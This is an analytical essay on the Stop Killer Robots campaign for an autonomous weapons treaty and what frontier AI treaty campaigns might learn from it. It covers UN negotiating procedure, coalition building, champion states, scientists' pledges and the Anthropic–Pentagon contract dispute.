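# The autonomous weapons treaty campaign as a model for frontier AI treaty advocacy

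## The two campaigns and why they are compared

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to keep discussing rules for autonomous weapons until 2028 but did not commit to a binding treaty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). This was a defeat for Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 non-governmental organisations that has campaigned for such a treaty since 2013. It was also one for the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who had wanted negotiations to start in 2026.

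A newer group of campaigns wants a treaty on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some of the same people work on both causes, and at least one of them has argued at length that a weapons treaty would be practice for an AI treaty. So the frontier AI campaigners have a practical reason to study the weapons campaign, which started a decade before theirs and has won large majorities at the UN but still has no treaty.

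### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once switched on, selects a target and applies force to it based on sensor data, without further human approval. One example is a drone that a soldier launches towards a stretch of front line, and that then picks out a vehicle by its shape and dives on it. The definition excludes drones whose pilots watch a video feed and decide when to fire. It does cover some older machines that hardly anyone wants to ban, such as the automated guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship.

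Campaigners usually mean something narrower by "killer robots". In *Fragile diplomatic talks on killer robots limp forward* (2018), the coalition Stop Killer Robots applied the term to weapons that would select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Meaningful human control is a proposed requirement that a person understand and direct each use of force well enough to answer for it. Approval alone would not meet this requirement, because an operator who has two seconds to confirm each target a computer suggests could hardly answer for the strikes.

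When the campaign began, autonomous weapons were mostly a prospect. Stop Killer Robots wrote in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that armies were now deploying them, for example in Ukraine. Three months later, ABC News reported more cautiously that activists could point to a few cases of armed drones able to strike on their own, but that armies had not yet deployed them widely.

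### How a weapons treaty comes about

Governments usually start by giving a group of diplomats a discussion mandate, which lets them meet for a set number of days and exchange views, with no duty to produce any law. If enough governments want to go further, they agree a negotiating mandate, which instructs the group to write a treaty text, usually by a fixed date. Much of the disagreement in Geneva has been over whether a particular wording amounts to a discussion mandate or a negotiating mandate.

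In December 2021, for instance, governments told their expert group to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures over ten days in the following year. Human Rights Watch (2021) called this vague and far short of the mandate needed to negotiate a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it. By contrast, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a real negotiating mandate in October 2026. Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the proposal provided for twenty-five days of negotiation in 2027 and required the group to hand over a draft protocol that same year. It listed no prohibitions and did not need to, because a negotiating mandate is meant to oblige diplomats to produce a text, and they argue about the contents afterwards.

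When the text is finished, the negotiating states adopt it, meaning they approve it as final. Adoption does not bind any state. Each state must then ratify the treaty, which means formally consenting to be bound by it, often after a vote in its parliament. The treaty enters into force once a set number of states have ratified it, and it binds only states that have ratified.

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with 128 parties. Its rules on weapons are mostly in five protocols, each covering one category. Advocates like to cite Protocol IV, on lasers designed to blind people, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) credits with prohibiting these weapons before their use became widespread. States adopted the protocol in 1995, and it entered into force in 1998, after twenty of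 them had consented to be bound.

CCW parties decide by consensus, which in practice means that a decision passes only if nobody objects. Any one of the 128 parties can therefore block a mandate before a text is drafted. A government that wants to keep its autonomous weapons can thus stop the others from writing a protocol in this forum, even though parties do not have to accept every protocol and it could stay out of this one. Stop Killer Robots was already complaining about this in 2018, when most states wanted more ambitious talks but got fewer days and no clear objective.

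The UN General Assembly has no such veto. All 193 member states have a vote, and resolutions pass by majority. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). But such resolutions are recommendations, which governments that voted against them can ignore. Advocates have thus spent years between the CCW, where the military powers take part but can block any agreement, and the Assembly, where advocates win votes but cannot bind those powers. The Assembly can also open treaty negotiations, and willing states can negotiate outside the UN, as Human Rights Watch pointed out they had done for landmines and cluster munitions.

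### Stop Killer Robots

Human Rights Watch and a handful of other organisations formed the coalition in New York in October 2012 and launched it publicly in London in April 2013. The other founders included Mines Action Canada, the British group Article 36, the Dutch peace organisation now called PAX, the Nobel Women's Initiative, and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of academics. Several had campaigned against landmines or cluster munitions before, and they kept working in the ways they had learned there.

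The coalition wants a treaty that keeps force under human control by prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. Its immediate requests to governments are usually smaller and more procedural. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots told them that they "must mandate negotiations" at the CCW's Review Conference in November, the main decision-making meeting, which the parties hold about every five years. A foreign ministry could agree to that without having decided its position on any particular weapon.

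### The campaigns for a frontier AI treaty

The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on AI, for signature in September 2024. States that join commit to keeping their use of AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty does not limit how powerful an AI system may become or what a company may build. Four campaigns have asked for an agreement that would set such limits.

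In late October 2023, just before the UK hosted the first global summit on AI safety, Tolga Bilge, a mathematics student and successful forecaster, and a small team published an open letter calling for governments to set up a working group at the summit to draft an AI safety treaty. The treaty would set worldwide limits on the computation used to train any single model, create a joint safety laboratory modelled on the physics centre CERN, and establish a commission to monitor compliance, comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to PRNewswire's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023), the signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), the Chinese AI governance expert Yi Zeng, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and Luke Muehlhauser, then a board member of the AI company Anthropic.

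The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it at a high-level UN meeting in New York, according to CeSIA (2025). CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, runs the initiative with another non-profit, The Future Society. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including eleven former heads of state and ministers and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. A red line here is a prohibition on some use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The organisers give examples, such as a ban on systems that copy themselves without authorisation, but deliberately endorse none of them,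 leaving the choice to scientists and diplomats.

A month later, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Superintelligence means AI that would outperform humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The unusual mix of signatories listed in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) includes the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last at least until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. It mentions neither a treaty nor who would impose the prohibition.

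ControlAI is a campaign group active in Britain, the United States and Canada. In its *Campaign Statement* for Canada, members of parliament and senators from several parties declare that their country should seek an agreement with other governments that bans the building of superintelligent AI and lets them verify one another's compliance, a "trust but verify" regime. By its own count, ControlAI has briefed more than 100 members of the US Congress and their staff since mid-2025 on the risk of human extinction and the case for a global prohibition. Its most visible ally in London is Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*.

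The four requests differ. Bilge's group wanted a ceiling on computing power for every developer. FLI and ControlAI want to forbid one kind of system that does not exist yet, and the Red Lines organisers want governments to agree that there should be limits before anyone settles which ones. None of the four has a negotiating mandate behind it, or a standing body of diplomats like the CCW's expert group. The Red Lines organisers planned to get only as far as starting negotiations by the end of 2026, through either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint declaration by willing states. Stop Killer Robots has been trying to get past that same point for most of its existence.

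### Autonomous weapons as a trial run

The two causes partly overlap. The Red Lines organisers list lethal autonomous weapons among their examples of what to prohibit, and they report that the subject came up at all six workshops they held after the launch. They also cite older weapons treaties as part of their case that an AI agreement is possible. On the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website, they argue that the 1997 landmine ban shows that middle-sized countries and civil society can produce binding law even when the largest military powers refuse to join.

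Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, made a more ambitious claim five years earlier. His *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020) argued that governing these weapons is "a dry-run, and precedent" for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human mental abilities. He was writing for effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. Many of them cared about catastrophic risks from AI and thought autonomous weapons a distraction. He also argued, without relying on AGI, that swarms of small armed drones could become weapons of mass destruction, and that machines that fight each other faster than people can intervene could escalate a small clash into a nuclear war.

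The trial-run argument starts from the similarities between autonomous weapons and AGI. In both cases, rivals feel pressure to race, and the race endangers all of them. Governments and militaries will certainly be involved in autonomous weapons and quite possibly in AGI. Both technologies raise the question of who is responsible for a machine's decisions, and both are dangerous early on because they are incompetent and later because they are competent. Aguirre also argues that the cooperation AGI would require between hostile powers has to be developed. Bodies that already work on AI rules, such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, leave out military matters to make agreement easier, so they get no practice with the issues that would matter most in a race between great powers.

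Aguirre thought autonomous weapons were the easiest place to get that practice. AI researchers disliked them. When FLI polled researchers on a list of principles for AI, the one against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons ranked first. The public disliked them too, by 61% to 22% in an international survey commissioned by Stop Killer Robots, though Aguirre warned that most people knew little about the subject and might change their minds. He added that few arms manufacturers were yet earning money from anything a treaty would ban.

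Commenters disputed nearly every step of this argument. One objected that a ban would set the wrong precedent. If AGI is coming, the commenter argued, it is more useful to practise building autonomous systems responsibly, and a ban would prevent that. Aguirre answered that he could not see what would be lost. He wanted governments to practise deciding together which human decisions a machine may take over, and then enforcing what they decided, and no one was proposing to ban every autonomous weapon anyway. In 2020 the commenter could write that "we don't want to lay the groundwork for a ban on AGI" and expect agreement, but FLI and ControlAI now campaign for a ban on superintelligence and would welcome a precedent for prohibition.

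Another reader thought a military precedent was the wrong one. This reader estimated at least a 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from work on science and engineering or on profitable commercial services, and saw no reason why a treaty about warfare would suit that case. Aguirre largely agreed, writing that if AGI came from private companies with little government involvement, the weapons work would be less relevant and bodies like the OECD more so. But since nobody knew how AGI would arrive, he thought it made sense to prepare for several possibilities.

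The reader was more right than wrong, since the frontier systems that the newer campaigns want to restrain are products of commercial companies. But commercial AI and weapons are less separate than either of them assumed. The Red Lines organisers say that Anthropic refused in early 2026 to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War, and that more than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their firms to hold to the same limits. A general-purpose model can be built into a weapon, and the two treaties would then regulate some of the same software.

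The commenter who wanted responsible development also doubted that weapons are the easy case. The commenter argued that defence companies could lobby for autonomous weapons, that national security is a powerful argument with any government, and that agreements on civilian AI or supercomputing ought to be simpler to reach. Agreement on AI weapons might look comparatively easy in 2020, but the commenter said that would change "in proportion to their battlefield utility". Aguirre replied that an agreement on something militaries do not care about would prove little, and that the value of this one lay in showing that they could accept limits on something that mattered to them. This is a fair answer about the value of success, but the commenter's forecast of how hard success would be looks better. Armies found a use for the weapons in Ukraine, and in Geneva in 2026 activists accused Russia and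 the United States of blocking stronger language.

The worry about goodwill is harder to judge. A reader expected that a weapons treaty would do little about military uses of AI and nothing about AGI, and feared that it would use up countries' and companies' willingness to accept global rules, leaving less for a treaty on AGI. Aguirre saw no basis for thinking this willingness was limited. His intuition was that each agreement instead helps later ones by creating precedents and mechanisms for them. He said a workable treaty on powerful AI was clearly more important if he had to choose, but he doubted that anyone would have to. He also acknowledged that he might be wrong, and that treaties might be like legislation, where a party has limited political capital. Neither side offered evidence. A failed campaign is also a poor test, because governments that have not accepted a limit have not used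 up whatever goodwill accepting it would require.

Aguirre had written that success on autonomous weapons would help prevent later arms races by making the participants recognise that cooperation serves their own interests. A commenter pointed out that every side in an arms race may already know that all would be better off stopping, and still build because none can rely on the others to stop. They lack a mechanism to make each side keep to an agreement. Aguirre agreed and apologised for the wording. This concession is important because it means that a weapons treaty would be useful practice for AI only to the extent that it included some way of checking and enforcing compliance. A treaty that merely expressed disapproval would be a much less useful precedent.

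The trial run has so far not produced the precedent. But Aguirre also promised experience, which governments and campaigners can gain even from a failed attempt if somebody examines what they tried.

FLI is best placed to carry such experience from one campaign to the other, since it works on both causes. It released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of killer drones, in 2017 and organised the superintelligence statement in 2025. One of Aguirre's critics considered this overlap a liability. The critic argued that governments and researchers who saw FLI push for a badly designed weapons rule would trust it less on AGI, so it should have a careful proposal before it campaigned at all. Aguirre answered that armed forces will adopt some policy on autonomous weapons whether or not outsiders take part, and that the policy would probably be worse without them. FLI has continued to campaign.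 Its president, Max Tegmark, signed both the 2023 treaty letter and the Red Lines call. After the Geneva decision in November 2026, he complained that states were content to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

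## Recruiting organisations, governments and scientists

### From four academics to a coalition

In 2007 Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield with no experience of campaigning, began asking governments to agree a code of conduct for autonomous weapons. Two years later he and three other academics, Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. For years they could not find a large organisation to take up the cause. *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) reports that Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross declined at first, dismissing the issue as "too science-fiction". As late as spring 2011, no non-governmental organisation had autonomous weapons formally on its agenda.

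That October the subject appeared in an internal planning memo at Human Rights Watch. Staff passed the memo around for about a year "with no particular urgency", as Mary Wareham of its arms division later put it. Article 36, a small British group, moved faster. Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash, who had worked together on the campaign against cluster munitions, had just founded it so that they could work on any weapon they chose. In March 2012 it became the first non-governmental organisation to call publicly for a ban. Human Rights Watch then started researching a report, *Losing Humanity*, which it published with a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School in November 2012.

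The founding organisations had met in New York before the report came out. Wareham recalled that her colleagues first approached groups they knew from the cluster munitions campaign and only later invited Sharkey. The founders agreed on a goal, made their own organisations the steering committee, and then asked others to endorse these decisions. The academics who had raised the issue therefore joined a campaign whose aims others had largely set.

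### Why the others followed

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had been following autonomous weapons since 2007, and at first used them as an example of a cause without a campaign. She explains the lack of a campaign by arguing that a few organisations act as gatekeepers. They have so much money, access and credibility that smaller groups watch what they do before committing themselves. If a gatekeeper adopts an issue, the others tend to follow, and if it declines, the issue usually stays obscure however serious it is.

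Carpenter names Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross as gatekeepers in disarmament. On the day *Losing Humanity* appeared, she wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that their presence or absence was "the single most important variable" in which weapons campaigns become prominent. She also thought it mattered that Human Rights Watch had produced a full report, because that takes far more thought and money than a press release. The campaign then grew much as she expected. By her count in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, nine well-known organisations joined the steering committee within a month, and 29 had formally joined the campaign by mid-May 2013.

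Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen give a different account. They interviewed campaigners, mapped the links between organisations' websites and traced individual careers through six disarmament campaigns, and they repeatedly found the same small group of people. Seven of the eight organisations on the autonomous weapons campaign's first steering committee had worked closely on the landmine campaign or, like Article 36, had leaders who had. These professionals often change employers but stay in the field, and they take up a new cause when the last one ends. Autonomous weapons had no victims yet and no recent event had put them in the news, but after the cluster munitions treaty came into force in August 2010, an experienced team was free to work on them.

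On this account, Human Rights Watch was reacting to others. Once Article 36, a smaller organisation, had called for a ban, Human Rights Watch had to move quickly or let somebody else define the issue. The Red Cross also did little to get the issue onto the agenda. Carpenter treats a September 2011 speech by its president, Jakob Kellenberger, as a turning point, but Kellenberger said that nobody had yet weaponised autonomous systems and that they might even spare civilians. The Red Cross had been late on landmines too, endorsing a ban only in February 1994, more than a year after six organisations founded the campaign against them.

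Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen are right that Article 36 made its call first, but that call produced no coalition by itself. The other groups came together when Human Rights Watch approached them. Carpenter's theory still explains this step, which should interest anyone starting a campaign. A small group can publicly propose an idea first, but it will probably still need a large group to get involved before others join.

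Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen also argue, on weaker grounds, that Human Rights Watch demanded a ban because this suited its staff's skills, whereas the academics had wanted regulation. But Carpenter writes that at a meeting in Berlin in 2010, the academics' committee had itself proposed a norm against deploying autonomous weapons.

Recruiting old colleagues was quick and cheap, but some of them contributed little beyond their names. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom was the best-connected organisation in the coalition by Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen's measure. Yet their June 2017 search of its disarmament website found 28 mentions of "killer robots" and 228 of "nuclear ban negotiations". Article 36's own priorities that year were explosive weapons and a nuclear ban. Three weapons campaigns were competing for the same donors, and Wareham said that funding had "just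 been dropping off".

### Members, money and the Red Cross

By the end of 2025, the coalition had grown to 301 member organisations in 76 countries, a tenth more than a year earlier, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*. Nine organisations sit on the steering committee, which sets the strategy and oversees membership, small grants and staffing. Five of them (Human Rights Watch, Article 36, Mines Action Canada, PAX and the Latin American network SEHLAC) attended the founding meeting in New York. The academics' committee still has its seat, and Amnesty International also has one.

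The coalition's members do most of the campaigning within countries. In Paraguay, the group TEDIC turned its office into an exhibition on AI and automated violence, drew more than 200 visitors, and persuaded another member of parliament to sign the coalition's pledge. Spanish campaigners met their defence minister. In Bogotá, the Colombian campaign against landmines helped run a four-hour workshop for members of Congress and their advisers. In 2025, 41 parliamentarians in eight countries signed the pledge. The central office pays for campaigners to attend the UN talks, including nineteen who went to New York in May 2025.

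For several years Mines Action Canada handled the coalition's staff and accounts. The coalition is now an independent Swiss association with an office in Geneva. It began operating in this form in August 2025, so its first accounts cover only five months. In that time it received about 1.2 million Swiss francs, mostly through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, and spent about 480,000. Communications cost 111,000 francs, staff 106,000 and support for national campaigns 68,000. If those months were typical, the central office spends a little over a million francs a year, and members also pay for much of their own work. This is a small budget for a worldwide campaign, and relying on one main funder makes the coalition's finances fragile.

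The Red Cross works with the coalition without being a member. Its experts spoke alongside Stop Killer Robots at two UN side events in New York in 2025 and taught at the Bogotá workshop. The arrangement suits both. Governments have given the Red Cross a formal role under the Geneva Conventions, and it depends on their trust to visit prisoners and reach people in war zones, so it cannot easily shame them in public. The coalition can, and the Red Cross supplies legal analysis that diplomats will accept from a neutral body. In 2021 the Red Cross, Carpenter's second gatekeeper, finally backed new binding rules.

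### Winning over governments

Earlier campaigns had a champion state, a government that leads the diplomacy for a treaty. Canada led on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions. Stop Killer Robots still had no champion state when Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen wrote in 2019. Britain, which had backed the campaign for an arms trade treaty, had publicly opposed a ban on autonomous weapons in 2015, and Norway was staying out of the discussion.

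Governments were slow to support a ban. By November 2018, 28 countries had called for one, and by 2020 the total had reached only 30. Of the 28, 26 were associated with the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries outside the big military alliances. Many of these countries worried less about civilian deaths than about rich countries gaining another military advantage over them.

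Austria then took the lead. It has brought a resolution on autonomous weapons to the UN General Assembly every year since 2023, most recently in 2025 with about thirty co-sponsors. In April 2024 it also hosted a world conference on the subject in Vienna. Three regional conferences had prepared for it in 2023. Costa Rica hosted one for Latin America and the Caribbean in February, Trinidad and Tobago one for the Caribbean states in September, and the Philippines one for Asia and the Pacific in December.

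*Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, credits all four meetings with strengthening support for a treaty. Regional meetings bring together states with common interests, let campaigners concentrate their efforts, and give poorer countries more of a voice than they have in Geneva. Earlier regional meetings, in Maputo in 2017 and Santiago in 2018, helped build support for a 2022 political declaration on bombing in towns and cities.

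All three regional hosts co-sponsored Austria's resolution in 2025. This fits the clinic's view, although governments willing to host such a conference were probably already sympathetic.

By then, the kind of country supporting a treaty had also changed. In September 2025 Brazil spoke in Geneva for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft text being discussed there. Stop Killer Robots' annual report lists nineteen European countries among them, including Germany, Norway and France. France had earlier ruled out any new law on the subject. Four more states joined in November 2025. A year later, halfway through the Review Conference, the coalition announced in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that support had more than tripled since 2020.

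Some of this growth may come from a change in what countries are asked to support. The 30 countries counted in 2020 had called for a ban. The coalition now asks for a mix of prohibition and regulation, which a government with a modern army can accept more easily. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Britain were not on Brazil's list. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" at the Review Conference, and the other countries had to drop it under the consensus rule.

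Researchers at the Harvard clinic interviewed fourteen campaigners from three global campaigns, six other organisations and a think tank. Three of the fourteen work for Stop Killer Robots. The interviewees described shrinking budgets, stricter American visa rules and fewer passes to UN meetings. The clinic's main advice was that campaigners should spend less effort on diplomats in Geneva and New York and more on officials in national capitals, because domestic policymakers increasingly decide these questions on grounds of national interest. Alma Taslidžan of the aid organisation Humanity & Inclusion wanted campaigners to "speak less in Geneva and more in Nairobi and Brussels and DC". The clinic also thinks that national groups persuade their own governments better than foreigners do, so global campaigns should give them information, analysis and, where possible, money.

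The study records what campaigners believe. The clinic co-published *Losing Humanity*, whose lead author, Bonnie Docherty, is also a senior arms adviser at Human Rights Watch, and nobody interviewed the officials the campaigners are supposed to persuade. Still, the advice makes sense, because work at the UN has won over most of the governments it could, and a good speech in Geneva will not change US policy. The advice is less useful for Russia, where independent groups have little room to lobby.

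### Scientists

In February 2013, Human Rights Watch emailed Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, to ask for his support for a campaign against killer robots. The request puzzled him because he belonged to the organisation's Northern California committee and knew it for investigating atrocities committed by people. He recalls in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that he suggested computer scientists might start with a professional code of conduct, including a rule against designing algorithms that can decide to kill humans.

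Two years later Russell addressed the CCW in Geneva on whether such weapons were feasible. Campaigners, including Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel Peace laureates, had been saying the weapons might arrive within 20 to 30 years. Russell's colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops", and he told the diplomats that all the components already existed. So the scientists were useful partly because they could correct other campaigners. The talk made Russell very popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but the Americans and the British did not like it.

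Russell and others then published an open letter in July 2015 calling for a ban. It drew 4,667 signatures from AI researchers, including almost all the leading figures in the field, and nearly 27,000 from other people. Newspapers around the world covered it, and even the *Financial Times* endorsed a ban.

Such letters have a hopeful precedent. In 1966 American biologists and chemists warned President Lyndon Johnson that biological weapons would become a cheap means of mass extermination. His successor, Richard Nixon, renounced them in 1969, and a treaty followed. The AI letter has had no comparable effect in Washington. Nixon had become convinced that biological weapons would make the United States less safe, but Russell suspects that American and British officials think they need autonomous weapons to stay ahead of rivals who will build them anyway.

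By late 2019 Stuart Russell had concluded that repeating the case for a ban more energetically would not help. Max Tegmark of FLI, which had paid for Russell's film *Slaughterbots*, invited advocates and opponents of a ban to his house in Boston, including people from the military and from diplomacy. After a slow start they began to discuss a compromise that would ban only small weapons designed to kill people, by setting a minimum size and explosive charge. The major powers could have kept their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Russell thought this better than nothing, but he expected manufacturers to push constantly against the limit, and he regretted that the compromise would accept the principle of machines deciding whom to kill. A large coalition with a public position would have found it hard to hold such a conversation, but the scientists could because they spoke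 only for themselves.

### Company promises and the Anthropic case

Scientists and companies can also promise to restrain themselves. In 2016 Roger Carr, the chairman of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, called it "fundamentally wrong" to leave killing decisions to machines and said his company would never allow it. In 2018 FLI organised a pledge not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons. Thousands of researchers signed, as did Google DeepMind.

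The same year, several thousand Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The protest had worked faster than any treaty campaign, but its result depended on Google's management, which removed the commitment in February 2025.

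Anthropic kept to its contract limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance in 2026, and the US government punished it. After months of failed negotiations, Secretary Pete Hegseth's Department of War designated the company a supply chain risk in March under two laws. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Anthropic argues that AI is not yet reliable enough to be safe in autonomous weapons, but it has not objected to them in principle.

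In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of the designations. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, as ABC News reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

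In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the department could reasonably doubt that Claude would work when needed. Its reasons were that Anthropic builds restrictions into its Claude models, that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that the two sides had recently argued over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation overseas.

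On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The full court has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

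On the claim of retaliation, the majority held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company had argued for more regulation of AI. If this reasoning stands, an American AI company may lobby for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but it risks losing government business if it imposes the same limits on the military through its own contracts. Company pledges would then be a poor substitute for a treaty, and companies that want such limits would have a commercial reason to prefer a law that also binds their competitors.

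### Recruiting for a frontier AI treaty

The frontier AI campaigns have gathered more famous names in three years than Stop Killer Robots has in thirteen, but they have less organisational support. The organisations behind the Red Lines call only signed a text, whereas Stop Killer Robots has members who choose to work on a common plan, some of them with small grants. Individuals signed the FLI statement, and ControlAI is a single organisation. Some members of the weapons coalition also gave it little more than their names. But a treaty campaign needs people in capitals such as Asunción or Bogotá to visit the foreign ministry, and signatories have no particular job to do after the announcement.

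ControlAI is already doing what the Harvard clinic recommends. Its founder, Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, counts more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada who warn of extinction and call for binding limits on superintelligence. This is impressive next to the 41 parliamentarians whom the much larger weapons coalition signed up in 2025, but those 41 came from eight countries on three continents, including Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Paraguay. A campaign that wants a General Assembly resolution needs supporters in countries like these, because each has one vote, just as Britain does. In both campaigns, a lawmaker's signature does not commit their government to anything.

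None of the four frontier AI campaigns is led by an organisation of Human Rights Watch's standing. The most obvious candidates are the same gatekeepers as in the autonomous weapons campaign, but they work on human rights and the laws of war, which cover only part of what worries people about superintelligence.

Stop Killer Robots might be easier to recruit. In 2025 it widened its work to military AI that recommends targets to people, and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, wants to "break down silos" between civilian and military AI. Its experienced campaigners would bring contacts and knowledge of UN procedure, but also their own account of the problem, in which AI harms people by reducing them to data. Sharkey's experience suggests that campaigners who care mainly about human extinction might then be invited late to a meeting about their own issue. That may be worth accepting, since the academics'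 committee gained a worldwide campaign and kept a seat on the board.

The lack of a champion state is a bigger gap. Miotti wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then lead an international agreement, but admits that the US government has very little interest in cooperation. Canada, Norway and Austria were able to lead on weapons because a government can host conferences and draft resolutions without having a leading arms industry. A mid-sized country could do the same for frontier AI now, and a few regional conferences would be among the cheapest parts of the weapons campaign to copy.

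That might not restrain anyone, because most states have no frontier AI company to regulate. But a few smaller states have some leverage over the industry. Miotti points out that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and that a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of those chips. The Netherlands would therefore be a more powerful champion for an AI treaty than Austria can be for a weapons treaty, if campaigners could persuade it to take the role.

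The campaigns differ most in where their experts work. Sharkey and Russell were university professors with nothing to sell. They could judge from published research what a camera and a small drone could do, and understand the danger without an arms manufacturer's help. By contrast, the most capable AI systems belong to the companies a treaty would restrain, and those companies decide which outsiders may examine those systems and how closely.

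Campaigners therefore quote the industry itself. To show that superintelligence is dangerous, Miotti cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the threat to humanity's existence, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei on how little anyone understands about what happens inside the models. Such statements persuade people because they seem to go against the speaker's interest. But a company can stop making them. It can also offer to help write the rules and then propose a threshold that its own next model would meet.

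A government can also dismiss expert advice when it comes from a supplier. Anthropic knows its own models better than the Pentagon does, but its warning that they were too unreliable for autonomous weapons did not persuade Hegseth. Employees can speak a little more independently. Some at OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which competes with both firms. University scientists and retired researchers are freer still, so a frontier AI campaign would do well to recruit them first, though their knowledge of the newest models will quickly become outdated once they lose access.

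## How the campaign described the problem

The groups that founded Stop Killer Robots had spent years describing landmines and cluster bombs as weapons that kill civilians, and at first they described autonomous weapons the same way. They have since added four other arguments and kept most of the earlier ones. Their choice of argument matters because it affects how opponents can answer. If campaigners argue that machines cannot recognise civilians, for example, a government can promise to build a better machine.

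### Machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers

The laws of war let armies attack enemy soldiers but forbid them to target civilians, a rule called the principle of distinction. Landmines were an easy case, since a mine explodes under whoever steps on it. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (Rosert and Sauer 2019) traces how campaigners applied this argument to robots. The academics' committee warned of dangers to civilians in the first sentence of its founding statement, and Human Rights Watch initially focused mainly on whether the weapons were "inherently indiscriminate".

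Campaigners argue that nobody can program a machine to recognize a civilian. Whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer guarding his animals depends on what he is doing, who is around him and what is normal in his village. In their view, a programmer cannot write a rule for this, and a system trained on examples lacks the social understanding to work it out.

The obvious objection is that the technology may improve. A machine does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure, and it feels neither fear nor a desire for revenge. Armies could also confine it to places with few civilians, such as the high seas. Campaigners can reply that no machine yet judges these situations as well as a person, but that reply fails if one ever does. Rosert and Sauer, who want a ban, thought the argument about civilians might not stay valid. They also disliked its implication that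 killing soldiers by algorithm is acceptable as long as civilians are safe.

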